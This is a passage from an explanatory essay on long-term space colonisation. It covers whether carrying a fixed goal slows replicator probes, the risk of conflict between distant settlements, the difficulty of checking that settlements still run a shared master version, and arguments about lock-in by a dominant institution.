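Even then, a goal other than speed might not be much of a handicap. Finnveden and colleagues cite Shulman, who argued in 2012 that error correction could keep colonists' values stable over such distances. The gardeners could also expand as fast as anyone until no unclaimed stars remained, and plant their gardens afterwards. They would only need to carry their goal with them. The densest storage that Armstrong and Sandberg consider reasonably imaginable is a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom. A two-terabyte master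 stored this way would add about one part in 100 billion to the mass of a 30-gram replicator. If that slowed the probe in the same proportion, it would fall a tenth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can go, so tiny differences in speed can't add up indefinitely.

This reply works for goals that can wait. A civilisation that refuses to dismantle planets with life on them, or that holds a vote before each launch, can't postpone those commitments until the race is over. Selection would act more strongly against such limits on how a civilisation expands than against its goals for what to do with the stars later.

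### Rival powers

The philosopher Émile Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney argue that expansion into space would create dangerous rivals. Settlers in different places would become less alike, no government could police them all, and each settlement might fear that another would strike first. Distance makes this fear hard to ease. If someone 100 light-years away launched a weapon at 99% of the speed of light, the people it was aimed at could see the launch only about a year before the weapon arrived.

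Ellery reaches a similarly grim result for first contact between alien civilisations. If they meet only once and know nothing about each other's behaviour, each side's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game-theory model, is to destroy the other. Settlements that share a master version are better placed, because each knows exactly what the other started with and they have the same rules for settling disputes.

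Neither side can easily check whether the other still runs that master. A report from a settlement 100 light-years away is a century old when it arrives. Attestation also depends on trusting whoever made the hardware, and a distant settlement makes its own chips. If it had abandoned the master, it could build chips that gave false attestations.

Exact copying only partly answers this objection, which is about conflict. The harm from the rivalry would depend on whether attack is easier than defence. A defender can draw on the energy and materials of a whole solar system, while an attacker has to bring or build everything it uses, so many rivals might leave one another alone. The founders' goal would then survive in some places and disappear in others.

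Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorised departures, since anyone who escaped could build a competing civilisation. This would matter less once the institution controlled all the resources within reach. They also count it as a form of lock-in if many independent groups leave in different directions and can never coordinate. Before the first ships left, the founders would therefore have to agree on the shared master, the rules for disputes and the power to revoke keys.
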